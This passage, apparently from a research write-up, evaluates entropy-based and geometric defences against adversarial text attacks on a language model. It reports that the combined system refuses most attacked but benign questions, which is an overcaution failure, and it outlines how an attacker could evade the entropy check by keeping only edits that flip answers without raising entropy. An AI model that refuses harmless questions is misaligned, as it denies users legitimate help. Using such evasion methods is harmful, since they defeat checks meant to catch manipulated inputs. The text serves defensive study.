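| CommonsenseQA | 70.5% | 87.2% | 86.5% | 11.8% |
| Social IQA | 75.5% | 94.1% | 96.8% | 3.0% |

The combination gave very few wrong answers, mostly because it gave very few answers at all. The geometric defence alone answered far more of the attacked questions correctly.

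These attack recipes are meant to preserve a question's meaning, so a refused input is often a reasonable question with a typo or an odd synonym, not malicious text that it would make sense to refuse. On Social IQA, a set of questions about everyday social situations, the system refused 0.3% of clean questions and 96.8% of attacked ones. An underconfidence attacker could therefore use off-the-shelf tools to make the system refuse nearly every question.

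To cause overconfidence, an attacker would need to adapt the recipes, which Abouzaid and colleagues leave to future work. The entropy defence may do little to stop such an attack. On the undefended model, typo attacks cut accuracy on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, to 11.7% but raised first-token entropy by only 0.12 nats on average. The rejection threshold for that dataset was 1.62. An attacker who already tries many edits could keep only those that change the answer without raising the entropy or lowering the probability of "sure".
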